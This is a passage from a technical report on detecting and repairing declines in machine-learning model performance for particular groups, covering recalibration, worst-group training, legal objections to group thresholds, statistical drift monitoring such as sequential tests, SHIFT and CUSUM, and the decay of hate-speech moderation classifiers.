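The percentile method redraws the audit's cases at random many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate, so both intervals use the same data and have the same width. The basic method gave almost five times as many correct conclusions as the percentile method, but also 14 times as many wrong ones, including 13 false claims that updating had reduced the gap. It was the least reliable method in the table, yet an organisation would choose it if it picked the method that most often gave a definite answer.

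Even the percentile method, the most cautious of the three, was inconclusive in 96% of audits of 12,500 labelled cases each. Few hospitals could collect that many for one audit.

Part of the difficulty comes from measuring only the size of a gap, regardless of which group it favours. Two groups with the same true positive rate will rarely have exactly the same rate in a sample, and every chance difference counts as a gap. Small gaps therefore look larger than they are. In one example, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the audit overstates the frozen model's gap by 2 points on average and the updated model's by almost nothing, so it estimates the harm from updating at about 3 points instead of 5.

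Averaging over more periods reduces the random variation but not this bias, so the intervals narrow around the wrong value. In that example, the percentile interval contained the true D in only 12% of audits, but 58% of audits correctly detected an increase and none gave a wrong result. Ceross and Zhu recommend checking the size and direction of a change separately, because an interval can miss the true size and still show the correct direction.

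The result also depends on how the audit weights records. Ceross and Zhu applied frozen and updated employment models to census records from 29 states. Updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when records were weighted by the number of people they represent. With both methods, updating raised the false positive rate for Black people.

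### Recalibrating each group separately

The most direct repair for the surgical example is a separate intercept for each group. The large group would get an α of −0.69, which halves its odds, and the small group would get zero. *KAISEN* uses a slightly more flexible version,

log-odds of the new prediction = α × log-odds of the old prediction + β,

with its own α and β for each group. As long as α is positive, this keeps the order of patients within a group but can change their order across groups.

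Correcting the model for each group requires enough recent labels from that group. Treatment can also distort those labels. If doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment works, fewer of them have the predicted outcome, and the model seems to have overestimated their risk. Recalibrating to those outcomes would lower the predictions for the patients who benefited from being flagged. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) addresses this by estimating what would have happened without treatment, which requires good data on who received treatment and why.

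People also belong to several groups at once, and correcting predictions for women could make them worse for older patients. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that handles overlapping groups. Its users list features such as age and country, and the system searches for combinations where predictions are too high or too low. Because one correction can disrupt another, it repeats the search until predictions stop improving on held-out data. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. It beat ordinary recalibration in 24 of 27 live trials, and in a separate comparison of more than 120 models, it reduced calibration error in 86% of them. These figures cover all cases together, so they don't measure how much small groups gained.

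### Correcting for prevalence without labels

Labels often arrive late. For prevalence shifts, Asiaee and Aryan propose a three-stage method, TAP-GPPS, that needs only recent inputs and each person's group.

1. **Estimate each group's new prevalence.** In a pure prevalence shift a group's true positive rate t and false positive rate f stay fixed, so the share flagged reveals the prevalence: π = (share flagged − f) / (t − f). If t is 80%, f is 10% and the model now flags 31% of the group, the prevalence is 21/70, or 30%.
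2. **Correct the predictions.** The method multiplies each person's odds by the ratio of the group's new odds to its old odds. If prevalence rose from 10% to 30%, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 49%.
3. **Choose a threshold for each group.** The thresholds flag the same share of every group, and the method picks the share with the lowest estimated error.

On artificial data, the method cut the gap in the share flagged from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%. Choosing separate thresholds without correcting the predictions left a gap of 2.3 points. On census income data with an artificial shift, the gap fell from 18.9 points to 1.3 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the shift made the groups more alike, accuracy fell by only half a point.

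Flagging the groups at equal rates widened other gaps between them. In the artificial data, the combined difference in their true and false positive rates grew from 0.03 to 0.15, and the gap in positive predictive value grew from 14 to 23 points. An organisation worried about unequal errors could stop after the second stage, which restores calibration if it was good before.

The two-stage correction works only if nothing but prevalence has changed. Suppose prevalence in the example stays at 10%, but a faulty sensor doubles the false positive rate to 20%. The model then flags 26% of the group, and the first stage estimates a prevalence of 23%. The second stage would raise everyone's predicted risk even though the disease had not spread.

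### Training for the worst-served group

Another option is to change what the refit minimises. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the usual formula for worst-group training:

choose the model f that minimises max Σ λ·L(f).

L(f) is a group's average loss, and the maximum is taken over all sets of group shares λ. The worst case always puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so a group's size no longer matters.

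Worst-group training can help considerably when an ordinary model neglects a small group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on census data in which the mix of education levels differed between training and testing. An ordinary model classified only 8% of its worst-served group correctly, and worst-group training raised this to 56%. The groups combined race with income, which the model had to predict. High-earning Black people made up about 1% of the records, so a model could get nearly all of them wrong and still be accurate overall.

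Results on hospital data are less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested worst-group training, separate models for each group and equal sampling of groups on five prediction tasks, the largest with 212,140 patients. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better for any group than ordinary training on all patients' records. Equal sampling did improve calibration for Black patients in a model of hospital deaths. But with groups defined by age, worst-group training made that model worse, particularly for younger patients. They conclude that helping a badly served group may require more data or better measurements.

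Worst-group training, like the worst group's score, does not respond to a decline in any group that still does better than the worst one. In Pfohl and colleagues' model, losses were mostly highest in the groups where deaths were most common, so a younger group, with a lower death rate, could easily decline without affecting either.

### Repairing only the affected group

A developer can also replace the model only for the group on which its performance has declined. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) makes this a rule for accepting outside contributions. *Diversified Ensembling* (2024), a report on a student competition that used the method, explains that a contributor submits a group and a model that does strictly better than the old one on that group. The system then uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else.

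Repairs can still conflict when groups overlap. A new model for young people might be less accurate for young women, whom an earlier repair had helped. The framework checks for this and, if an earlier group would lose accuracy, returns its members to a previous version of the model. Such reversals were common in its tests on census data.

This rules out closing a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group. But confirming that each repair is a real improvement requires enough labelled cases, and a model fitted to one small group may perform poorly. In a test on New York employment data, the combined system was more accurate for several groups than the models trained only on those groups.

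### The objection to separate thresholds

Several of these repairs treat people differently because of their group, which may be illegal. The U.S. Code prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That would plausibly cover both group thresholds and recalibration by group in a hiring model. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of course notes, says that employers may take group membership into account if this makes a test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. The provision contains no such exception, so an employer who did this would be taking a risk.

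The prohibition covers employment, and the law elsewhere is less clear. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that technical papers often oversimplify the law by equating any use of a protected trait with illegal differential treatment. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that the Supreme Court's ruling against affirmative action in college admissions rests on a constitutional clause that does not apply directly to private companies, but concedes that training a model to select equal shares of each group may raise legal concerns. British law may be stricter. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) argues that forcing equal rates where groups truly differ could harm the protected group and would most likely be unlawful discrimination.

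Separate thresholds are also morally objectionable if the predictions are well calibrated in every group, because two people with the same risk then receive different treatment. This objection applies fully to the third stage of TAP-GPPS, which sets thresholds to equalise the share flagged across groups.

The objection that group-specific thresholds treat equal risks differently does not apply when the predictions are wrong for one group, because a common threshold then already does so. After the pooled update in the surgical example, patients with an actual risk of 40% have a predicted risk of 42% in the large group but only 26% in the small one. A hospital that wanted to monitor everyone with an actual risk above 40% would therefore need a threshold of 42% for the large group and 26% for the small one. Recalibrating the predictions for each group would have the same effect and let the hospital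 use a single threshold, though recalibration would still use group membership.

The hospital might avoid using group membership by recording who received the new treatment. With that input and enough recent outcomes, one model and one threshold could serve both groups.

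## Detecting a group's decline with few labels

Before a developer can repair a model for one group, someone has to notice that the model has got worse for that group. This takes labelled cases from the group itself, and a random sample contains few of them if the group is small. A standard formula gives the number of the group's cases that a comparison of two periods requires in each period:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

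Here p₁ and p₂ are the group's accuracy in the earlier and later periods. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is its chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives about 680 cases per period. If the group makes up 2% of the system's cases, a random sample needs about 34,000 cases per period to include that many.

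| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Group's cases per period | Random cases per period, if the group is 2% of traffic | Group's cases per period, with a correction for 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 2,500 | 125,000 | 5,450 |
| 85% | 680 | 34,000 | 1,485 |
| 80% | 200 | 9,800 | 430 |
| 75% | 97 | 4,800 | 210 |

An organisation that knows each case's group can avoid most of this work by *oversampling*, which means labelling a larger share of the small group's cases than of other cases. Labelling only the 680 cases from the group saves 98% of the labels. The saving shrinks when many groups matter. If 50 separate groups each supply 2% of the cases, a random sample already contains about the same number from each, so oversampling saves nothing. To calculate an overall average after oversampling, staff have to weight each group by its real share of cases.

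A large test at launch also helps. If it measured the group's original accuracy precisely at 90%, about 320 new labeled cases are enough to detect a fall to 85%. Detecting that the gap with another group has widened takes more cases, because the other group's accuracy is uncertain too. If that group stays at 90%, staff need to label about 1,250 cases from each group in each period.

Some groups have too few cases to detect a decline. The problem is worst for the true positive rate, since only real positives count towards it. In the surgical study of US veterans, Native American patients had about seven cases of pneumonia a quarter, so collecting 680 would take 24 years.

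### Many groups and repeated checks

An analyst who tests 50 separate groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect two or three alarms even if nothing has changed. The chance of at least one is 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. Each group then has a 0.1% risk, z₁ rises to 3.29, and the number of cases needed from each group rises from 680 to 1,485. That number grows slowly as more groups are added, reaching about 2,090 for 1,000 groups.

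An analyst who can accept a few false alarms may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It uses each group's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one observed. The analyst sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no bigger than its rank times 0.1%, and flags that group and every group before it. If this flags ten groups, the cut-off is 1% instead of 0.1%, and a comparison at that cut-off needs about 1,020 cases. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the procedure to identify groups that a model disadvantages.

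The procedure relies on accurate p-values, and tests on small groups can produce inaccurate ones. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined the procedure with four tests on simulated data. With two of them, the share of false flags was well above the target at the group sizes simulated.

Checking the same groups repeatedly causes a similar problem. Testing 50 groups every week means 2,600 tests a year, and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each would produce about 130 false alarms. Adding new cases to the old ones before each check does not solve this. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stream of outcomes whose true average never changed. They repeatedly calculated an ordinary lower limit for the average, with a 10% chance of error at any one check. As the stream grew to 1,000 cases, the chance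 of at least one error soon rose above 10%.

### Labels that come late or not at all

A hospital can measure 30-day survival a month after surgery, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. If a group takes out 680 two-year loans over a year, the lender needs three years from the first loan to collect all 680 outcomes. A decline that began with the first of those loans would affect two more years of borrowers by then.

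Some decisions never produce a label. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A group's repayment rate can therefore stay high even if the model starts to reject reliable borrowers from that group. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and give these cases extra weight. Weighting can't correct for applicants who have no chance of being approved. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) shows how to test for a gap between groups when the chance of observing a case differs between people and changes over time.

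Another option is to let a second model guess the missing labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate a model's error rate from many guessed labels and then correct the estimate with a few true ones. In its basic form,

estimated error = error by guessed labels, on unlabelled cases + (true error − error by guessed labels, on labelled cases).

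They tested this on a language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 guessed ones at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, at about step 500 when guessed labels were added, and at about step 450 when the best labelling model made the guesses. The team allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm and tracked only the average error. To track a small group this way, an organisation would still need true labels from that group, because a correction based on everybody's labels would not fix guesses that are wrong mainly for the group's members.

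Using no labels at all is riskier. *FMMO* (2026) proposes a set of warning signs that require no labels, but notes that calculating a group's false positive rate does require them. In one of its experiments, fairness worsened after the data drifted, but a common tool for explaining predictions did not rank age, the relevant feature, among the five most influential inputs before or after the drift.

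People who suffer an error can also report it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group's share of complaints exceeds its share of users. If its share of complaints is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its members make at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, then its rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75/1.25). Applied to mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method needed only a fraction of the data to identify groups that earlier research had found to be worse off.

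The test can miss harm to a group that under-reports it. If the group's members are harmed at twice the average rate but report each event half as often, their share of complaints equals their share of users, and the test detects no problem. Changes in reporting can also look like drift, for instance after a newspaper tells one group's members how to complain.

### When nobody recorded the group

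Many organisations do not know their users' race, language or disability, because they never asked or because the law limits what they may collect. They can guess who belongs to a group from names, addresses or writing style, but wrong guesses make any decline in accuracy for that group look smaller than it is.

Suppose a group makes up 2% of 10,000 cases, and a tool that guesses membership tags 80% of the group's cases and 2% of everyone else's. It tags 160 cases from members and 196 from other people, so only 45% of the tagged cases belong to the group. If the AI system's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% for members and stays at 90% for everyone else, its accuracy on the tagged cases falls by about 2.2 points. Detecting this takes about 3,070 tagged cases per period, compared with 680 if every tagged case belonged to the group.

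Guessing who belongs to a group can also make the model's accuracy for that group look worse than it is. A tool that recognises a dialect will most easily identify the people who write it most heavily, and the deployed model may serve those people worst. Accuracy among the tagged members would then be lower than in the group as a whole.

### Searching every common group: DriftInspector

An organisation with good records still has to decide which groups to test. DriftInspector, the method that Giobergia and colleagues tried on altered census data, tests every combination of attributes that is common enough in the training records.

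1. Before launch, list all combinations, such as "female, under 36, private sector", that cover at least a chosen share of the training records. The experiments used 1%.
2. Set aside a reference window of cases from a period when the model worked normally.
3. As labels arrive, fill a current window with recent cases and calculate each group's accuracy in both windows.
4. For each group, divide the size of the change in accuracy by its statistical uncertainty. Call the result t.
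5. Raise an alarm if t exceeds 5 in any group, and rank the groups by t.

To keep tiny samples from giving extreme results, the method estimates accuracy as (correct + 1) / (total + 2). For example, a group with three correct cases out of three gets an estimate of 80% instead of 100%.

The census data had 14 attributes, which yielded 192,099 groups. With an ordinary 5% test, thousands of them would raise false alarms. A threshold of 5 is much stricter, since chance exceeds it only about once in 1.7 million tests on a large sample. Even across 192,099 groups, this implies a false alarm in at most about 11% of comparisons, however much the groups overlap. The measured rate was 1.6%. (The team found 5 to be the best threshold for small groups on this same dataset, so other data might need a different one.)

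The injected drifts were severe. In the census data, the team picked a group at random and reversed the correct answers for a growing share of its members. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they blurred the pictures of the chosen group. DriftInspector missed 15% of the drifts in the census data and 2% of those in the photographs. DDM, the most accurate of the detectors that monitored overall performance, missed 25% and 12%, respectively.

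A five-point decline would be much harder to find. Each window of census data held about 4,070 cases, so a group making up 10% of the data had about 407. By the sample-size formula, a threshold of 5 would reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 75% in a group that size. In a group making up 1% of the data, or about 41 cases, accuracy would have to fall by more than 50 points to be reliably detected.

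One fault also sets off many alarms, because each person belongs to many groups, so a manager who counted alarms would greatly overestimate the number of separate problems. In one test the team blurred photographs of young people with big lips, lipstick and wavy hair, who made up 7.5% of the test set. The model's accuracy on them fell by 62 points, but 16 other groups had a larger t, many of them subsets of the blurred group. When the team removed groups that added little to a broader one, the blurred group ranked second.

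The method also misses any group that was rare in the training records but has since grown, because it fixes its list of groups before launch. An organisation could rebuild the list periodically, but it would have no reliable reference accuracy for the new groups.

### Testing whether any group has declined: SHIFT

Singh and colleagues' test, SHIFT, uses part of the data to find one group that may have declined and the rest to check it, which avoids a separate test for every group. An expert first sets a minimum group size and a tolerance τ, the smallest drop in performance that matters. The first stage then locates the drop, and the second identifies which variables explain it.

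1. On one part of the data, estimate the model's average error for each kind of person under the old conditions, Z₀(x), and under the new ones, Z₁(x). Collect everyone for whom Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) is greater than τ.
2. On the remaining data, test whether these people's error has really risen by more than τ. This tests for an outcome shift, and a similar search looks for a group that has lost accuracy because its inputs changed.
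3. If either test finds a loss, take each variable, or small set of variables, in turn. Test whether a change involving only those variables would account for the loss in every sufficiently large group, to within τ.

The third step rules out a variable as an explanation only if the data show that it leaves a significant loss unexplained. With little data, the test may not rule out any variables, so a long list of possible explanations can simply be the result of a small sample.

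Singh and colleagues tried the test on two real datasets. In one, a model trained on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. SHIFT found a group, about half of the people in the Louisiana data, for whom accuracy was 19.4 points lower. Demographic variables could explain the loss. When the team used those variables to update the model for that group only, the overall c-statistic rose from 0.69 to 0.75. Retraining for everyone gave 0.73. The difference between the two results was well within the margin of error, but retraining for everyone appeared to make predictions worse in another group.

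The second model, from an academic hospital, predicted hospital readmissions. It was 6.1 points less accurate at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, and 15.4 points less accurate in a group that made up 42% of that hospital's patients. The test flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. Once the team corrected this discrepancy, the accuracy loss from changed inputs was no longer significant. The group's accuracy alone would not have led them to this fault.

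Both experiments compare places, not dates. The affected groups were also large enough to lower the average noticeably, so neither experiment shows that SHIFT can find a decline that an average hides. A simulation came closer to testing this, with a change that affected under 8% of cases and lowered overall accuracy by only half a point. With 2,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of trials, compared with 26% for the better of two existing methods.

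Singh and colleagues advise setting the minimum group size so that every group has at least 100 cases. By the standard sample-size formula, 100 cases per period are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 75%, but far too few to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

### Monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests

Dolin and colleagues want statistical tests like these to become routine in medicine. They cite a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance. If it has, the hospital looks for the patients who account for the drop and collects more labels from them.

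Their separate test checks for errors that concentrate in particular groups. It marks each prediction as right or wrong, then compares the joint distribution of patients' features and these marks between two periods. If errors have moved from younger patients to older ones, the distribution changes even if the total number of errors does not. But it also changes if more older patients arrive and the model is as accurate for them as before, so a positive result needs further checking before anyone concludes that a group is worse off.

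Dolin and colleagues leave the identification of the affected group as an open problem. They state it as a search for the group A with the largest fall,

maximise (old performance in A − new performance in A), where A has at least r members,

but they offer no procedure that solves it with guaranteed error rates. Part of the difficulty is that chance exaggerates the largest fall, as it does the worst group's score. SHIFT addresses this by testing its candidate on new data, at the cost of having fewer cases for each step. Dolin and colleagues also list gradual declines within groups as unsolved, since each period may differ too little from the one before. To save labels, they suggest labelling the cases about which the model is least certain. This could miss a group for which the model has become confidently wrong.

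### Alarms that stay valid under continuous checking

*Sequential tests* let an analyst look at the data after every case without adding to the risk of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper limit U for the model's error at launch and a lower limit L for its error since then. They construct L so that, with high probability, it is correct at every moment at once. The alarm sounds when

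L > U + tolerance,

and the chance that it ever sounds falsely is at most a level the user chose in advance. Labels can arrive late or in batches. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points, most distortions did not set off the alarm. Shifting and warping the digits consistently did, though to a person this was perhaps the mildest change.

When conditions keep changing, L applies to the average error since monitoring began, so the alarm is slow. Suppose a group's error stays level for three years and then jumps by ten points. If the tolerance is five points, the average would take another three years to exceed it, even with unlimited labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time step and responding to the first alarm. A false alarm is then certain to occur eventually, and the guarantee is about the average time until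 it does. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead develops tests that track the model's current risk.

Chugg and colleagues turn the comparison of two groups into a game. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on a gap. To compare true positive rates, take one real positive from each group at a time and write Y = 1 if the model flagged it and 0 if it did not. The gambler's money then changes by the rule

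new money = old money × (1 + λ × (Y for the first group − Y for the second)),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the pair. If the two rates are equal, no choice of stake makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. An analyst can therefore check after every pair and declare a gap when the money reaches 20. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the best stake is about 0.23, and the gambler needs roughly 520 pairs on average. In practice the gambler has to learn the stake from the data, which takes longer.

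In this form, the test would also detect a gap that existed at launch. To look for drift, the analyst can use the version that allows a gap up to a chosen size and set that size slightly above the gap at launch.

The method extends to many groups. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that such bets can be averaged without any correction, even when they depend on one another. An analyst with 50 groups could start one bet for each and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. But if only one group has declined and the other 49 bets have lost nearly everything, that one bet has to reach 1,000. This takes about 2.3 times as long as reaching 20, a delay similar to that of the Bonferroni correction. Averaging raises the alarm sooner than Bonferroni when several groups decline together.

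Identifying which groups have declined is harder than detecting that some have. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives methods for this that limit false reports relative to how long the monitor has run. They work even when the groups' data are correlated, as they are when groups overlap.

A cruder scheme divides the total allowed risk of error, α, among all the groups and every possible check of their results. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents, assigns a share of α / (G × n × (n + 1)) to the n-th outcome in each of G groups, and these shares add up to α. With 50 groups and α set at 5%, the margin of error after 680 cases from a group is 12 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points takes about 4,900 cases from each group. The guarantee that the total risk stays within α assumes that each group's rate of harm is constant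 during monitoring, so it does not cover drift.

Hospitals and factories often use a simpler tool called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far a measure exceeds its usual level. *KAISEN* applies it to the gap between patients with public or no insurance and patients with commercial insurance:

new total = max(0, old total + gap − usual gap − 0.005).

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold of at least 0.15. At that minimum, a gap that widens by five points adds 0.045 per window of 1,200 patients and sets off the alarm in the fourth window. A widening of half a point adds nothing. *KAISEN* reports both the delay before a true alarm and the average time between false ones, because a monitor could avoid every false alarm by never sounding or eliminate the delay by always sounding.

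*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* ran the CUSUM monitor on 21 pairs of models and datasets, with simulated deterioration. The monitor flagged nine pairs almost immediately because their gaps between groups already exceeded the limit of 0.1 at launch. It flagged five more after seven or eight steps of deterioration and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap grew from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay above the limit long enough. The team chose the size of each deterioration, so the counts describe how the monitor behaves rather than how often real models decline.

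Mathematical guarantees fail when real data break their assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested one family of sequential alarms on streams of real forecasts, and the alarms went off in all 135 runs at every threshold. The paper advises users to run the monitor on data known to be clean and count the alarms before trusting it.

### How many groups to watch

The main reason to watch many groups is that nobody knows in advance which one will decline. The damaged visit counts at the safety-net hospital affected frequent users of the emergency department, a group that a standard audit by race and sex would not include. Going from 50 groups to 1,000 also raises the number of cases needed from each by only about 40%.

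But staff can learn to ignore alarms when there are too many, and investigating each one takes time that a hospital could spend on patients. Some responses to alarms also do harm. In the study of forecasts, the adjustment made after an alarm was harmful, and the benefit came from a separate component that updated without waiting for alarms. Correcting for the number of groups tested reduces false alarms but makes real declines harder to detect, which matters most for small groups.

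An organisation can set tolerances in advance, so that staff hear only about losses large enough to act on, but this requires more labels. If a group's accuracy has fallen by five points and the tolerance is two, the test has to detect the remaining three points, which takes about 2.8 times as many labelled cases as detecting the full five. An organisation that cannot label that many cases may have to accept a higher risk of false alarms for the groups it worries about most.

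It could also watch fewer groups and choose them by expected harm. With oversampling, going from 50 groups to five cuts the total cases needed per period from about 74,000 to about 5,100, although the number needed from each group falls only from 1,485 to about 1,020. Total harm favours large groups, so the ranking should also use harm per person.

As a compromise, analysts can screen all groups and confirm any decline before alerting staff. Suppose they test 50 separate groups at a 5% risk of a false alarm, then retest the flagged ones at a 2% risk, using fresh cases from both periods. A group that has not declined is flagged by both tests only 0.1% of the time, the same rate as with the Bonferroni correction. If one group has declined by five points and each test has a 90% chance of detecting it, the two tests need about 50,000 labels per period. The Bonferroni correction needs 74,000 for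 the same overall chance of detection. Retesting delays the alarms, but staff see only confirmed ones.

Dolin and colleagues describe a trade-off between false alarms, delay, labels and the level of detail about groups, and they ask organisations to state openly which of these they have put first. To do this clearly, a hospital that sees thirty members of a group a year would say that its tests cannot detect a five-point decline for that group, and that it relies on complaints and on doctors who review individual errors.

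## Content moderation across languages and communities

Large online platforms moderate posts with classifiers, models that score each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform then removes the high-scoring posts or sends them to human reviewers. Removing harmless posts hurts the people who wrote them and raises the false positive rate. Missing abuse leaves its targets unprotected and lowers the true positive rate. A group can therefore be a set of writers, such as everyone who posts in Arabic or in a particular dialect, or a set of targets, such as people abused for their religion.

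Moderation systems can remove a community's harmless posts and also miss abuse aimed at that community. Members of frequently abused groups name their own group, quote insults to object to them, and reclaim slurs by using them among friends. A classifier that has learned to associate the group's name with abuse may remove these posts and still miss attacks that contain no obviously abusive words.

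### How vocabulary change ages a classifier

A classifier trained on posts that people labelled in the past will probably miss a new slur, because its training data contains no examples of it. The same happens when writers misspell a slur or replace it with a code word to get past the filter, and in that case moderation itself causes some of the drift.

Existing words can also change meaning. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", which used to mean only ham and became a political insult. This is an outcome shift because the same input now has a different label. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, study words such as "snowflake" and "ratchet" that gained a derogatory sense while keeping the harmless one. A filter that blocks these words also removes posts about weather and tools, but one that ignores them misses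 insults. The team used strict criteria to narrow 21,263 candidate entries to 19 such words, so the list does not show how common the pattern is.

Reclaimed slurs cause the opposite error. As a community starts using a slur in a friendly way, a frozen classifier keeps flagging it, so its false positive rate rises only for those writers. A new law or a manager's decision may also change what counts as abuse, even if nobody writes any differently.

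These changes probably happen at different speeds for different communities. News events affect some targets more than others. Di Bonaventura and colleagues note, for example, that certain terms for Asian people became more offensive during the Covid-19 pandemic. Training data is also uneven. *HateDay* (2024), a study of tweets from a single day, found that hate based on gender was often more common on Twitter than in academic datasets, and hate based on religion less common. A classifier trained on those datasets would have relatively few examples of gendered abuse to learn from, which might make it less accurate when the wording changed. But this evidence doesn't measure how fast accuracy declines for each group.

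### Classifiers tested across several years

Researchers in this field usually report an F1 score, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × true positive rate / (positive predictive value + true positive rate).

It is high only if both of them are high.

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) showed how quickly a moderation classifier's score can fall. The study used 256,173 reader comments that a large German newspaper received between November 2018 and June 2020, along with the newspaper's moderation decisions. A classifier trained on the first year's comments scored 0.66 in November 2019, 0.53 in March 2020 and 0.47 in June 2020. The word "corona", which was absent from the training comments, appeared about 3,000 times in the comments of March and April 2020.

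Old vocabulary does not explain the whole decline. The score of a second classifier, trained on the same number of comments from the entire period, also fell, from 0.69 to 0.57, although about two thirds of its training comments were old too. The gap between the two classifiers grew from four points to ten, which is a better guide to the effect of outdated training data than the total decline. Justen and colleagues also describe an earlier Italian study in which two classifiers' scores fell by 0.23 and 0.28 within six months.

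In the first experiment of *Hatevolution*, a more recent study, Di Bonaventura and colleagues had 20 language models and moderation tools label English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset as hateful or not. They compared each system's scores by year from 2017 to 2022. Fifteen of the 20 scored lower on hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017, and 19 scored higher on non-hateful ones. The researchers interpret this as a growing failure to recognise newer forms of hate.

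A simpler explanation for much of the drop in F1 is that the later samples contained less hate. A model that labels every post non-hateful has an F1 score on non-hateful posts of 2p/(1 + p), where p is their share of the sample. FLAN-T5-small never correctly identified a hateful post in any year, and its F1 scores on non-hateful posts were 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022. If it labeled every post non-hateful, then hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 29%. When hateful posts become rarer, a model's positive predictive value for them falls, which lowers its F1 on them even if its error rates stay the same.

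Those shares make it possible to estimate the error rates behind the published scores.

| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.49, 0.44 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 81%, 81% | 31%, 36% |
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.72, 0.50 | 79%, 70% | 41%, 45% |

On these estimates, the first three models detected the same share of hateful posts in both years. FLAN-T5-large seems to have got worse, but the 2017 scores suggest a sample of only about 120 posts, so a nine-point fall could be chance. Where the models' training cutoffs are known, they are 2021 or later, so most of the posts date from the period the training data covered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models decay after deployment.

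The second experiment better isolates the effect of new words. It used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence had a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", where the other had an older expression with the same meaning. Both sentences should get the same label, but six of the 20 models changed the label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o changed it in 9% and Perspective in 3%. New vocabulary alone can cause these errors, though most of the new words had nothing to do with abuse.

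Neither the German study nor the main results of *Hatevolution* divide the posts by target or by community of writers. They concern the average.

### Gaps between groups at a single moment

Many websites use outside moderation services instead of building their own. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services with over five million queries, using four datasets of hateful and harmless text. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written sentences that express hate without slurs. Perspective, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, wrongly flagged only 1% of ToxiGen's harmless sentences but missed 75% of its hateful ones.

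The table shows how well each service ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones in ToxiGen. The measure is a version of the c-statistic, so 50% is no better than guessing. For each group, half of the test sentences are about that group and half come from the whole dataset.

| Service | Women | Black people | Jewish people | LGBTQIA+ people | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86% | 68% | 77% | 69% | 80% |
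| Google | 76% | 66% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Microsoft | 71% | 66% | 64% | 49% | 68% |
| OpenAI | 82% | 87% | 86% | 86% | 93% |
| Perspective | 90% | 75% | 81% | 73% | 82% |

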